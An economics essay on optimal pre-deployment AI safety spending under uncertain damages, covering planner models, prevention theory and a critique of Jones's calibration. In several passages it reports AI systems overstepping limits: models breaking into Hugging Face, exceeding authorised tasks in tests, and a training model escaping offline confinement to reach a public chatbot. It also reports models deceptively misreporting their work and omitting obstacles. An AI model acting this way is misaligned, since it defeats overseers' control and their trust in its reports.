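# Optimal Safety Spending Before AI Deployment When Damages Are Uncertain

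## The spending decision and its terms

Before a company releases an AI system, it can work to make harm from the system less likely or less severe. Pre-deployment safety spending is the money, computing power and delay that go into this work. Nobody knows in advance how much harm a particular system would do. Given that uncertainty, should a developer or a society spend more than, less than, or the same as it would if its average estimate of the harm were certain to be right?

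Uncertainty about damages might justify spending more on safety as a precaution. It might also justify spending less now, because the money could go to the wrong protections or because it could be better to wait for more information. If the errors in a damage estimate cancel out, the uncertainty might not affect the decision at all.

Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put actual spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to 0% of GDP.

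### What the spending consists of

Some safety spending goes to testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a model release, covers evaluations of biological and chemical capabilities, hacking ability and the ability to speed up AI research, followed by threat modelling and safeguards. A single test can be narrow. After OpenAI models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

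Developers also pay for research on alignment, which means making a system do what its developers and users intend, and for security. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI strengthened its protections against the model taking harmful cyber actions.

Much of what a lab spends on safety is computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, building more capable models and safety research, so any extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability work slows AI progress. In Gan's baseline, which is a scenario and not an estimate, AI progress goes through a critical period of 18 months, and halving the share of compute that goes to capability research lengthens that period by about four months.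 Customers are also worse off in that case because they get the better models later.

Not releasing a model also has a cost. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Part of that trade-off is in the product itself. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a model that persists when a task gets hard and one that reliably stays within its permissions.

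Shelving the model cost OpenAI less than the revenue from a flagship model, because it could still sell the predecessor. The day after the announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's standard token prices. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks past the planned date, depending on when in October the launch would have been. Society lost the extra value of the better model over those weeks. Neither Rai nor Bloomberg estimates this loss in dollars.

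OpenAI's loss from a pause differs from society's. When OpenAI paused some model work in August and its rival Anthropic did not, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release timelines just as both were preparing to go public. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is a loss to OpenAI but mostly a transfer for society, which loses only what the customer gives up by using their second-choice product.

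### The planner's problem

Economists handle decisions like this by imagining a planner who counts the gains and losses of everyone in society. The planner gives up some consumption today to lower the chance of harm later, and keeps spending until another dollar is no longer worth it.

In symbols, society has income y today, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, y − x. The probability that the AI system later does harm is p(x). It falls as x rises, though each extra dollar usually buys a smaller fall than the one before. Without harm, society later consumes c. With harm it suffers a loss L and consumes c − L. The function u converts consumption into wellbeing, or "utility", and β is the weight that the planner puts on later utility, a little below one. The planner picks x to make this total as large as possible:

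u(y − x) + β[(1 − p(x))·u(c) + p(x)·u(c − L)]

If some spending is worthwhile at all, the best x satisfies

u′(y − x) = −p′(x)·β[u(c) − u(c − L)]

where a prime marks the change per extra dollar. The left side is the wellbeing that society loses by giving up one more dollar now. The right side is the fall in probability that the dollar buys, multiplied by the wellbeing that the harm would destroy. At the best x, the last dollar of cost equals the last dollar of expected benefit.

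In an invented example, a system has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss if the developer spends nothing on safety. The first $1 billion of safety work cuts the chance to 3%, which is worth 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. The next $1 billion cuts it to 2.2%, which is worth only $0.8 billion, so the planner pays for the first and not the second. This calculation ignores the curvature of the utility function, which makes little difference when the loss is this small relative to world output. If the loss is instead equally likely to be $50 billion or $150 billion, the average is still $100 billion and the planner still spends $1 billion. Economists call this certainty equivalence, meaning that the decision depends on average damages and not on their spread.

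A well-known rule in computer security is similar. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to controls on AI agents and concludes that a programme spending more is "over-insuring". In the example above, the expected loss is $5 billion, so the cap is about $1.8 billion. The rule seems sensible for breaches that a firm can absorb, but it is a poor guide to harms that would take away a large part of society's consumption. A cap based on the expected loss is the same for a certain loss of $5 billion as for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5,000 trillion, which is many times what the world produces in a year.

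Extinction is the most extreme case. Jones writes the same problem with δ(x) as the probability of extinction and V as all the later utility that extinction would eliminate. His condition is u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV, where c is consumption today and V replaces the bracketed term. In his main case, V counts only the utility of people already alive.

Spending can also reduce L instead of p. Probability-reducing spending, which economists call self-protection, makes a harmful event less likely. Training a model to respect its permissions is an example. Severity-reducing spending, or self-insurance, limits the damage if the event happens. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours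 later. Monitoring limited how long the model could use the chatbot, although it didn't prevent the escape.

### Four things the planner may not know

The damage function relates the capability and level of protection of the system a developer releases to the harm that follows. In the planner's problem, p and L together represent this function. There are four kinds of ignorance about it, and they do not all change spending in the same direction.

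The size of the loss is uncertain. A released model might cost businesses a few billion dollars in break-ins, or it might cause human extinction. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, represents this difference by multiplying each period's utility by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption temporarily, whereas extinction sets the survival term to 0 permanently.

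The probability of harm is hardly better known. Jones works with a chance of extinction between 0% and 2% over the next decade or so, and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Measurements conflict even for narrower harms. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra looked far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Mint, simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software it relies on. The two tests measure different behaviour, so both results can be right, but it is not obvious which should change an estimate of p.

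Damages need not rise smoothly with capability, and no one knows where they jump. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI chose that threshold itself, and damages might jump there, far beyond it, or at a level that models have already passed. A planner therefore cannot tell whether the next small gain in capability will add a little harm or a great deal.

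The last unknown is how well the spending works, −p′(x) in the condition above, and it may have the least evidence behind it. Jones expresses it as the share of the removable extinction risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, and he lets that share range from 0 to 99%.

The Astra delay does not settle much either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that got GPT-6.1 Astra shelved. OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, so the delay may still have produced a real improvement. thezvi is more pessimistic, expecting tests to become more misleading over time, so that an equal score means alignment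 has worsened.

Any of these unknowns can take a mild form, known risk, or a severe one, ambiguity. The planner knows the odds but not the outcome under a known risk, and is unsure even of the odds under ambiguity. For example, a 2% chance of harm is a known risk, while a chance somewhere between 0% and 4%, with no good way to say where, is ambiguity. The Australian Treasury lecture uses the older name for ambiguity, Knightian uncertainty. A planner who treats 0% and 4% as equally likely gets an average of 2% and, in the problem above, spends exactly as if the 2% were known, provided that the spending has the same effect in both cases. Ambiguity itself affects spending when the planner cannot assign such weights or dislikes not knowing the odds.

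### Attitudes to risk, and the price of a small risk

Even when the planner knows the odds, it matters how widely the possible outcomes vary. Economists isolate this effect with a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. For example, a certain loss of $100 billion could be replaced with an even chance of losing $50 billion or $150 billion.

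Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. It arises when utility rises more slowly as consumption grows, so losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining a dollar raises it. For example, someone with an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $150,000 this year would consume $100,000 on average, but under the utility function that Jones uses, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain $75,000.

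Prudence is the tendency to save more when the future is riskier. Formally, it is a positive third derivative of utility. A person can have either prudence or risk aversion without the other. If a person earns $100,000 this year and will earn $100,000 next year, with no interest and no impatience, they have no reason to save. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be $50,000 or $150,000, a person with Jones's utility function saves just under $15,000. With a quadratic utility function, whose third derivative is zero, the person would dislike the gamble but save nothing, because an extra dollar next year would be worth the same on average as before.

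When the harm is death, the planner needs a way to compare lives with dollars. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $10,000 each to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million, which is about what US agencies use. It is not the price of any particular person's life. Jones applies it to a 1% risk and gets $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. Spending that much can still be reasonable, since it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life and society could spread the payment over a decade or two. The method is most reliable for small risks, because people cannot pay more than they have, and what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death is weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-5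 chance.

### Why climate economics is the comparison

Economists have studied this kind of decision longest for climate change. The damages may be very large, nobody can predict them closely, and some are irreversible. A country that cuts emissions pays this decade to avoid warming later in the century, and carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for anyone to correct a mistake quickly. Researchers already use this work to model AI risk. Gan, for example, starts from models in environmental economics in which the chance of a catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls, and adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers that chance.

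## How a wider spread of damages changes the best level of spending

We could ignore the curvature of the utility function in the $100 billion example because the loss was small relative to world output. When the loss is large, the spread of possible damages affects how much the planner should spend. The planner should usually spend more when the spread is wider, but this depends on what the money buys and when society pays.

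### Paying before the harm

Suppose society can consume w₁ before the release of an AI system and w₂ after it. The planner spends x on making harm less likely, and the loss L that harm would cause is now uncertain. The best x satisfies

u′(w₁ − x) = −βp′(x)[u(w₂) − E u(w₂ − L)]

where E means the average over the possible losses. The bracket is the wellbeing that harm would destroy on average.

If utility is linear, each dollar adds the same wellbeing and the bracket is the average loss, E[L]. The condition becomes 1 = −βp′(x)E[L]. The spread of L does not appear in this condition, so certainty equivalence holds.

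A risk-averse planner spends more when damages are more spread out. If an even chance of a smaller or a larger loss replaces a sure loss of the same average size, the larger loss takes away more wellbeing than the smaller one saves. The bracket therefore grows, while the cost of a dollar today stays the same. The same is true of any mean-preserving spread, as Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) defined it in *Increasing Risk*.

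In this invented example, utility is the logarithm of consumption, society has 1 unit to consume in each period, and β is 1. The probability of harm is p(x) = 0.1e^(−50x), so it is 10% with no safety spending and falls by about 39% with each extra 1% of consumption spent on safety.

If harm would certainly destroy half of consumption, the bracket is 0.69 and the planner spends about 2.4% of consumption. If harm is equally likely to destroy 10% or 90%, the average loss is still half, but the bracket is 1.20 and the planner spends about 3.5%. This lowers the probability of harm to 1.7%, compared with 3.0% when the size of the loss is certain. With linear utility, the planner spends about 1.8% in both cases.

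A narrower spread has a much weaker effect. An even chance of losing 30% or 70% raises spending only to 2.7%. Most of the increase to 3.5% comes from the possibility of losing nearly everything, so a planner using this model should care much more about the size of the worse loss than about whether the milder one is 10% or 20%.

This result does not require prudence. A planner with quadratic utility, who is risk averse but not prudent, would also spend more. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey by Courbage, Rey and Treich, reports that risk aversion alone also determines the effect in two-period models where an extra risk depends on whether the loss happens. Similarly, in Magnani and Menegatti's model of prevention and cure, uncertainty about how bad a disease will be raises the best level of prevention, at least when prevention and cure do not interact.

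Uncertainty about how good the future will be *without* harm has the opposite effect. Suppose harm would leave society with 0.5 for certain, but a future without harm could bring either 0.5 or 1.5. A risk-averse planner values that gamble at less than a certain 1, so preventing harm is worth less, and spending falls from 2.4% to 2.0%. The benefits of AI may be about as uncertain as the harms, so a planner who accounts for uncertainty only in the damages will overstate the case for spending.

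### Paying in the same period as the harm

Early economic models of prevention put the spending and the loss in the same period. Ehrlich and Becker founded this literature in 1972, when they distinguished self-protection from self-insurance. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) traces many of the literature's puzzles to their observation that insurance moves money from good outcomes to bad ones, while self-protection, which lowers the probability of harm, takes the same amount from both. If the harm happens anyway, society bears the full loss and has also paid for the protection.

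With w now standing for consumption in the single period, the condition becomes

(1 − p)u′(w − x) + pE u′(w − x − L) = −p′(x)[u(w − x) − E u(w − x − L)]

The right side is the benefit of another dollar of safety, and a wider spread of L raises it as before. But the left side, the cost, now includes the value of a dollar after harm. If the planner is prudent, a wider spread raises that too, because a dollar is worth so much in the worst outcome. For a small spread, the benefit rises by more than the cost if

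−p′(x)/p(x) > −u‴/u″

The left side is the proportional fall in the probability of harm per unit of spending. The right side is absolute prudence, measured at the consumption left after the average loss. With logarithmic utility, it equals 2 divided by that consumption.

In the example above, the left side is 50 and the right side is about 4. Spending still rises, from 2.4% to 3.6%. A wider spread lowers spending instead when harm is likely and protection is weak. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.5e^(−5x), so that each 1% of consumption spent cuts it by about 5%. The planner spends 8.0% of consumption when facing a known loss of 60% if harm occurs, but 5.4% when that loss is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If society instead pays one period earlier, the same increase in spread raises spending from 13.6% to 16.0%.

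When the remaining probability of harm from AI is small, this reversal occurs only if the loss is enormous. With logarithmic utility and a 2% chance of harm left after the spending, a small extra spread lowers spending only if the average loss exceeds about 92% of consumption. The reversal does not occur in the case of extinction, because no one is left who could have used the money.

### What the prevention literature found

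Economists have mostly asked whether more risk-averse people spend more on prevention, which is a slightly different question. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) shows that they spend more on reducing the severity of a loss, but not necessarily more on reducing its probability.

*Increasing Risk and Self-Protection Activities* (1985) considers a larger loss, with the person compensated so that average wealth stays the same. It finds that spending on prevention can rise or fall without further conditions. Peter shows that, with Jones's utility function, spending falls only if the loss exceeds about 65% of the wealth the person would have without it and the probability of loss lies in a band around one half. Both conditions are far from the usual case of a small chance of moderate harm.

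Peter shows the role of prudence with an example. Someone has $200 and faces a 65% chance of losing $100. They can pay $30 to reduce the chance to 35%. Paying leaves their average wealth at $135 and doesn't change the variance, but it lowers the worst outcome from $100 to $70. Every prudent person declines the offer, and a person with quadratic utility is indifferent.

*The impact of prudence on optimal prevention* (Eeckhoudt and Gollier, 2005) generalized this result and concluded that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies". If a risk-neutral person would spend enough to leave a 50% chance of loss, every prudent person spends less. If the risk-neutral person's remaining chance of loss is below 50%, risk aversion pushes spending up while prudence pushes it down. *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited* (Li and Dionne, 2010) shows that a person whose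 prudence is positive and declines with wealth still spends more than a risk-neutral person if their absolute prudence is below a threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on the utility function, so in principle someone could measure it.

The effect of prudence depends on when the money is spent. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, moves the cost to the period before the loss and finds that prudence raises prevention. A prudent person wants more wealth in the period when the risk occurs, and paying early takes money from the safe period and raises average wealth in the risky one. In Peter's example, someone with logarithmic utility would accept the offer if the $30 came out of a separate $200 that they had for the previous year.

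Menegatti's result depends on leaving out saving and on setting consumption in the two periods so that people have no other reason to shift money between them. Peter reports that once people can save and borrow freely, Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again, because a prudent person can put money aside instead of preventing the loss. *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* likewise finds that saving can account for most of the response to a risk. When free saving at zero interest is added to the two invented examples, the wider spread still raises safety spending in both. It rises from 2.4% to 3.4% when the starting probability is 10%, but only from 9.0% to 9.6% when it is 50%. In the second example, saving also rises from about 11% to 13%. Saving is a poor substitute for safety spending if the same AI disaster would destroy the savings.

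Most pre-deployment safety spending seems better described as paid before the harm occurs. But some protections also make a model less useful later. A model that stops to ask for permission is less useful every day customers use it, including the days after something has gone wrong. The planner should treat this loss of usefulness as falling in the same period as the harm.

There is little evidence on how people behave. Peter describes laboratory experiments in which more prudent people spent less on prevention, as the same-period theory predicts. Two of them found no effect of risk aversion, while another found that it raised prevention, especially when the chance of loss was below one half. He considers the lack of empirical work the field's biggest shortcoming. It matters less for the planner's problem, which concerns what a society should do when stakes are large, because the experiments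 show only how people behave when stakes are small.

### Spending that limits the damage

Severity-reducing spending, such as monitoring, changes L itself. If spending y removes a fixed amount r(y) from any loss, and society pays a period earlier, the condition is

u′(w₁ − y) = βp·r′(y)·E u′(w₂ − L + r(y))

The right side contains the average value of a dollar after harm. A wider spread of damages raises this value if the planner is prudent and leaves it unchanged if utility is quadratic. Prudence is therefore the reason to spend more here, although it could work against spending that reduces the probability of harm.

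Many protections would remove a share of the loss instead. Shutting a system down in half the time might halve the damage, however large it was going to be. If spending removes a share a(y), the benefit on the right side is

βp·a′(y)·E[L·u′(w₂ − (1 − a(y))L)]

In this case, risk aversion and prudence both raise the best level of spending. When the loss is large, protection saves more dollars, and each dollar saved is worth more because society is poorer.

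Spending can also reduce the size of the loss instead of its probability. If the probability of harm stays at 10% and spending shrinks the loss to L·e^(−50y), the same rate at which it shrank the probability before, a planner with logarithmic utility spends 2.2% against a known loss of half and 2.4% against an even chance of losing 10% or 90%. The spread adds only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for probability-reducing spending. Linear utility gives 1.8% in both cases. The spread matters less here because the best level of spending cuts the 90% loss to about 27%, whereas probability-reducing spending makes that loss rarer but leaves it just as large.

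The timing of the payment also matters less when spending reduces the severity of harm. If the planner pays in the same period as the harm, the last dollar is worth spending only if it saves more than a dollar when harm occurs, so on balance it improves the bad outcomes. A modestly wider spread around the average loss therefore still leads a prudent planner to spend more.

The results on risk aversion are also more consistent. *Risk Aversion and Optimal Prevention* (2026) shows that greater risk aversion always raises severity-reducing spending, even when protection only works beyond some minimum effort. It shows the same for probability-reducing spending only under extra conditions. Courbage and colleagues describe an exception for protection that may fail, since a cautious person may not want to pay for something that could fail in the worst case.

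Some safety measures, such as limiting what a model can access, make a break-in both less likely and less damaging. Peter and Zhang (2026), in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection*, find that prudence lowers spending on such measures, while the effect of risk aversion depends on how likely the loss is. So the clear result for measures that reduce only severity doesn't apply to every measure that limits damage.

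### When the cause of the damage is uncertain

So far the average loss has stayed the same. But a planner is often uncertain about a cause, such as how many essential services an AI-run cyberattack could take down, and works out the damage from that. If damages are convex in the cause, so that each further service lost does more harm than the one before, then by Jensen's inequality uncertainty about the cause raises the average damage.

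Suppose damage rises with the square of the number of services lost, and the best guess of that number implies a loss of half of consumption. If the true number is equally likely to be 30% below or 30% above the best guess, the loss is either 24.5% or 84.5% of consumption, which averages 54.5% rather than 50%. With the same probability function as before, a risk-neutral planner who pays to lower the chance of the attack now spends 2.0% instead of 1.8%. A planner with logarithmic utility spends 3.3% instead of 2.4%. The higher average loss alone would raise that planner's spending to 2.7%, and the spread of losses accounts for the rest.

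The risk-neutral planner is responding here to average damages, which are higher than they looked, rather than to the spread itself. A planner who has put a best guess into the convex damage function has underestimated the average and should correct it. If the planner has already averaged over all the possible damages, that average includes the effect of convexity and nothing further should be added for it.

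Spending may also reduce the cause itself, for example by separating services so that an attack reaches fewer of them. In that case the average damage is not enough, because the planner needs to know how much damage another dollar would remove. Suppose damage is the square of the cause, and spending lowers the cause from a to a − x. If a random shock ε with an average of zero then hits, average damage is

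E[(a − x + ε)²] = (a − x)² + Var(ε)

where Var is the variance. The shock makes the average damage worse, but spending can't do anything about the second term, so the benefit of another dollar is the same as without the shock. Now suppose instead that an unknown factor s, with an average of 1, multiplies the cause. Average damage is then

E[s²(a − x)²] = (1 + Var(s))(a − x)²

and the benefit of another dollar rises with the variance. If s is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3, each dollar prevents 9% more damage on average.

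Jensen and Traeger (2021), in *Pricing Climate Risk*, find the same distinction in climate policy. The unknown factor in their case is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which determines both how warm the world gets and how much warming each further ton causes. Ordinary temperature fluctuations affect only the first of these. For a risk-neutral planner, the uncertainty about the climate's response changes the value of cutting emissions in proportion to

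Dam₂·ε(2 + Dam₃·ε)

where Dam₂ measures how convex damages are, Dam₃ measures how that convexity changes with temperature, and ε is the percentage rise in temperature when the unknown factor rises by 1%. With random fluctuations, only the product of Dam₂ and Dam₃ remains. Since Dam₃ is zero for quadratic damages, certainty equivalence holds in that case. Jensen and Traeger point out that many earlier climate models combined exactly these assumptions, which is why uncertainty had no effect on their recommended policies.

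The unknown factor seems closer to the situation before an AI release. If nobody knows how capable a new system is at breaking into computers, that uncertainty affects both the total damage and the amount a safeguard would prevent. Bad luck in when or where an attack happens is more like a temperature fluctuation.

Jensen and Traeger expect convex damages to become concave eventually, because total production, or at least the capital stock, limits physical damage. Near that limit, uncertainty lowers the average damage instead of raising it. If the best guess is that an attack would destroy everything, for example, the only other possibilities are less damaging. Convexity therefore gives a risk-neutral planner a good reason to spend more against moderate harms that could grow, but not against harms that are already close to total.

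### The direction of the effect in each case

The planner in the table is risk averse and prudent unless noted otherwise. "Earlier" means society pays in the period before the harm.

| What is uncertain | Type of spending | Best level of spending | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss, same average | Either type | Stays the same | Linear utility |
| Size of the loss, same average | Probability-reducing, paid earlier | Rises | Risk aversion is enough; free saving can weaken the effect |
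| Size of the loss, same average | Probability-reducing, paid in the same period | Rises or falls | For a small spread, rises if −p′/p exceeds absolute prudence after the average loss |
| Size of the loss, same average | Severity-reducing, paid earlier | Rises | Prudence, joined by risk aversion if the spending removes a share of the loss |
| Size of the loss, same average | Severity-reducing, paid in the same period | Rises | Modest spread |
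| Consumption if no harm happens | Probability-reducing, paid earlier | Falls | Consumption after harm is unaffected |
| Cause of the damage | Probability-reducing | Rises, even with linear utility | Damages convex in the cause |
| Cause of the damage | Probability-reducing | Can fall | Linear utility; damages close to their upper limit |
| Unknown factor that multiplies the cause | Reduces the cause | Rises, even with linear utility | Quadratic damages |
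| Random shock added to the cause | Reduces the cause | Stays the same | Linear utility and quadratic damages |

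## What calibrated models of AI risk recommend

Uncertainty about damages can raise or lower optimal safety spending. To estimate how much to spend, economists calibrate a model by putting real-world numbers into its equations. Jones calibrated a model of extinction risk from AI, and in his main case society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing that risk. However, this figure depends on an inconsistency in the model's units. With the units corrected, optimal spending is zero at the 1% risk he assumes, but still several percent of GDP if the risk is about 5%.

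### Jones's model

Jones treats extinction as a single event that either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of T years. If society spends x during the period, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, α measures how effective the spending is, and N is the number of people who each spend x. Jones sets N to 1, so one representative person stands for everyone. However much society spends, a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀ remains.

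Jones sets α through ξ, the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, using αN = −T·log(1 − ξ).

In the baseline, the risk is 1% and the period lasts ten years. Half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, cutting the total risk to 0.75%. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces this multiple to about 120 because he discounts the future by 1% a year and because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives.

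With this risk function, the condition for the best level of spending becomes

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ · βV/u′(c)

The left side rises with spending and the right side falls, so there is at most one solution. In the baseline, the solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also writes the condition in a form that is easier to check by hand. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety,

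s/(1 − s) = η · δ · (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. At the baseline solution, η is 0.275, the remaining risk is 0.67% and the value of life is about 103 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.19, and s is 15.8%.

For a rough lower bound, Jones multiplies an η of 0.01 by a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, which gives 1.8%. His July 2025 slides get the same 1.8% from an η of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Either pair might be reasonable, but both inputs changed by a factor of ten between presentations, so there clearly isn't much evidence behind them.

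Jones then changes one input at a time. Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling it to 2% raises the best level to 23.2%. The best level falls to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the removable risk, because safety work then reduces risk too little for the money. It also falls, to 12.5%, if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80%, because society then needs less safety work.

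Some inputs lead the model to recommend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it protects. Jones approximates the condition as

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline WTP is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and spending is worthwhile. If only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half, the left side would be 0.6 and the model would recommend zero. It would also recommend zero if the risk without spending were 0.1%.

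### Why the average recommendation is misleading

Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones runs the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range (a Monte Carlo simulation). For example, the risk without spending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 2%, and the value of a life anywhere between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

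If Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, average optimal spending rises to 18.4%. If he instead allows the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending falls to 12.8%.

In each run of the simulation, the planner knows every input before choosing how much to spend. A real planner has to choose one level of spending without knowing which run describes the world, so the 8.1% is not an estimate of the right amount to spend under that uncertainty.

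Suppose the risk without spending is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and the other inputs are at their baseline values. A planner who knew the risk would spend nothing in the first case and 23.2% of GDP in the second. A planner who has to choose before finding out should spend 15.8%, the same as if the risk were known to be 1%, because the planner's total is linear in the probability of extinction, so only the average probability matters. Averaging the two spending levels gives 11.6%, which is too low because the best level of spending isn't linear in the risk.

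Averaging the best spending levels can also give too high a figure. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 0.4%, the best levels are zero and 5.9%, which average 2.9%. But a planner who doesn't know which risk is the true one should spend nothing, because the average risk of 0.2% is too low for even the first dollar to be worthwhile in Jones's equation.

When all of Jones's uncertain inputs vary together, choosing a single level of spending in advance gives about 10.6% of GDP instead of 8.1%. The calculation is harder than in the two-outcome examples because the effectiveness of spending is inside an exponent, so its spread matters as well as its average. The 33.1% of runs with no spending are possible worlds in which the money would turn out to have been wasted. A planner who can't rule them out may still be right to spend, so 33.1% is not the probability that society should do nothing.

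Crost and Traeger made the same point about climate policy in 2013, using a version of DICE, a common model of the economy and the climate, with uncertain climate damages. They compared the average of many Monte Carlo runs with the policy of a planner who accounts for the uncertainty in every period. Averaging gave the wrong size for the effect of uncertainty on policy, and sometimes the wrong direction. It could even produce contradictory results, with larger emission cuts but less spending on them.

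### Counting all ten years of cost

A more serious problem is that spending 15.8% costs more than twice what the protection is worth. In the baseline, safety spending cuts the risk of extinction by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones's adjustments for age and discounting would lower that to about $23,000. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person.

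The mismatch comes from how Jones measures income. In the risk function, society's income for the period is ten years of GDP, so spending 15.8% of it means spending 1.58 years of GDP, which is enough to eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk. But when he compares the cost with the value of life, he treats the same income as one year of consumption, so the model counts ten years of benefits and one year of costs.

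Treating the 15.8% as a single year's payment doesn't fix this. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* calculates the baseline this way, as 16% of $86,000 per person. If we use consumption of $56,000 instead, the payment is about $8,800. But one year of spending at this rate would eliminate only about 10% of the removable risk, a reduction worth about $5,200.

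The error doesn't affect Jones's simple calculation from the value of a statistical life, because that calculation counts every year of cost. It spreads the $100,000 per person over 20 years, which comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. But it assumes the money removes the whole risk, and Jones says the answer has to be adjusted for how well the spending works.

Later presentations of Jones's results have not corrected the units. The August 2025 slides use the same equation and report the same results. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, still gives an average of just over 8% of GDP. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

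To make the units consistent, we can measure the value of life in ten-year incomes, so that it is worth 18 of them instead of 180. The condition becomes

e^(αNx) = (αN/T) · φδ₀ · βV/u′(c)

with V measured as before. The only change is the division by T. In the baseline, society now spends nothing. A full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and eliminating all of it is worth 0.6 years of GDP. Society would be giving up a year's GDP for something worth about 0.3 years. The first dollar does a little better than the average dollar, but it still buys only about 42 cents of protection.

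The table compares Jones's equation with the corrected one. The left column contains his published results, except for the last two rows, which apply his equation to higher risks.

| Case (other inputs at baseline) | Jones's equation, % of GDP a year | Consistent units, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0 |
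| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0 |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% risk | 32.6 | 8.3 |
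| 10% risk | 39.5 | 15.8 |

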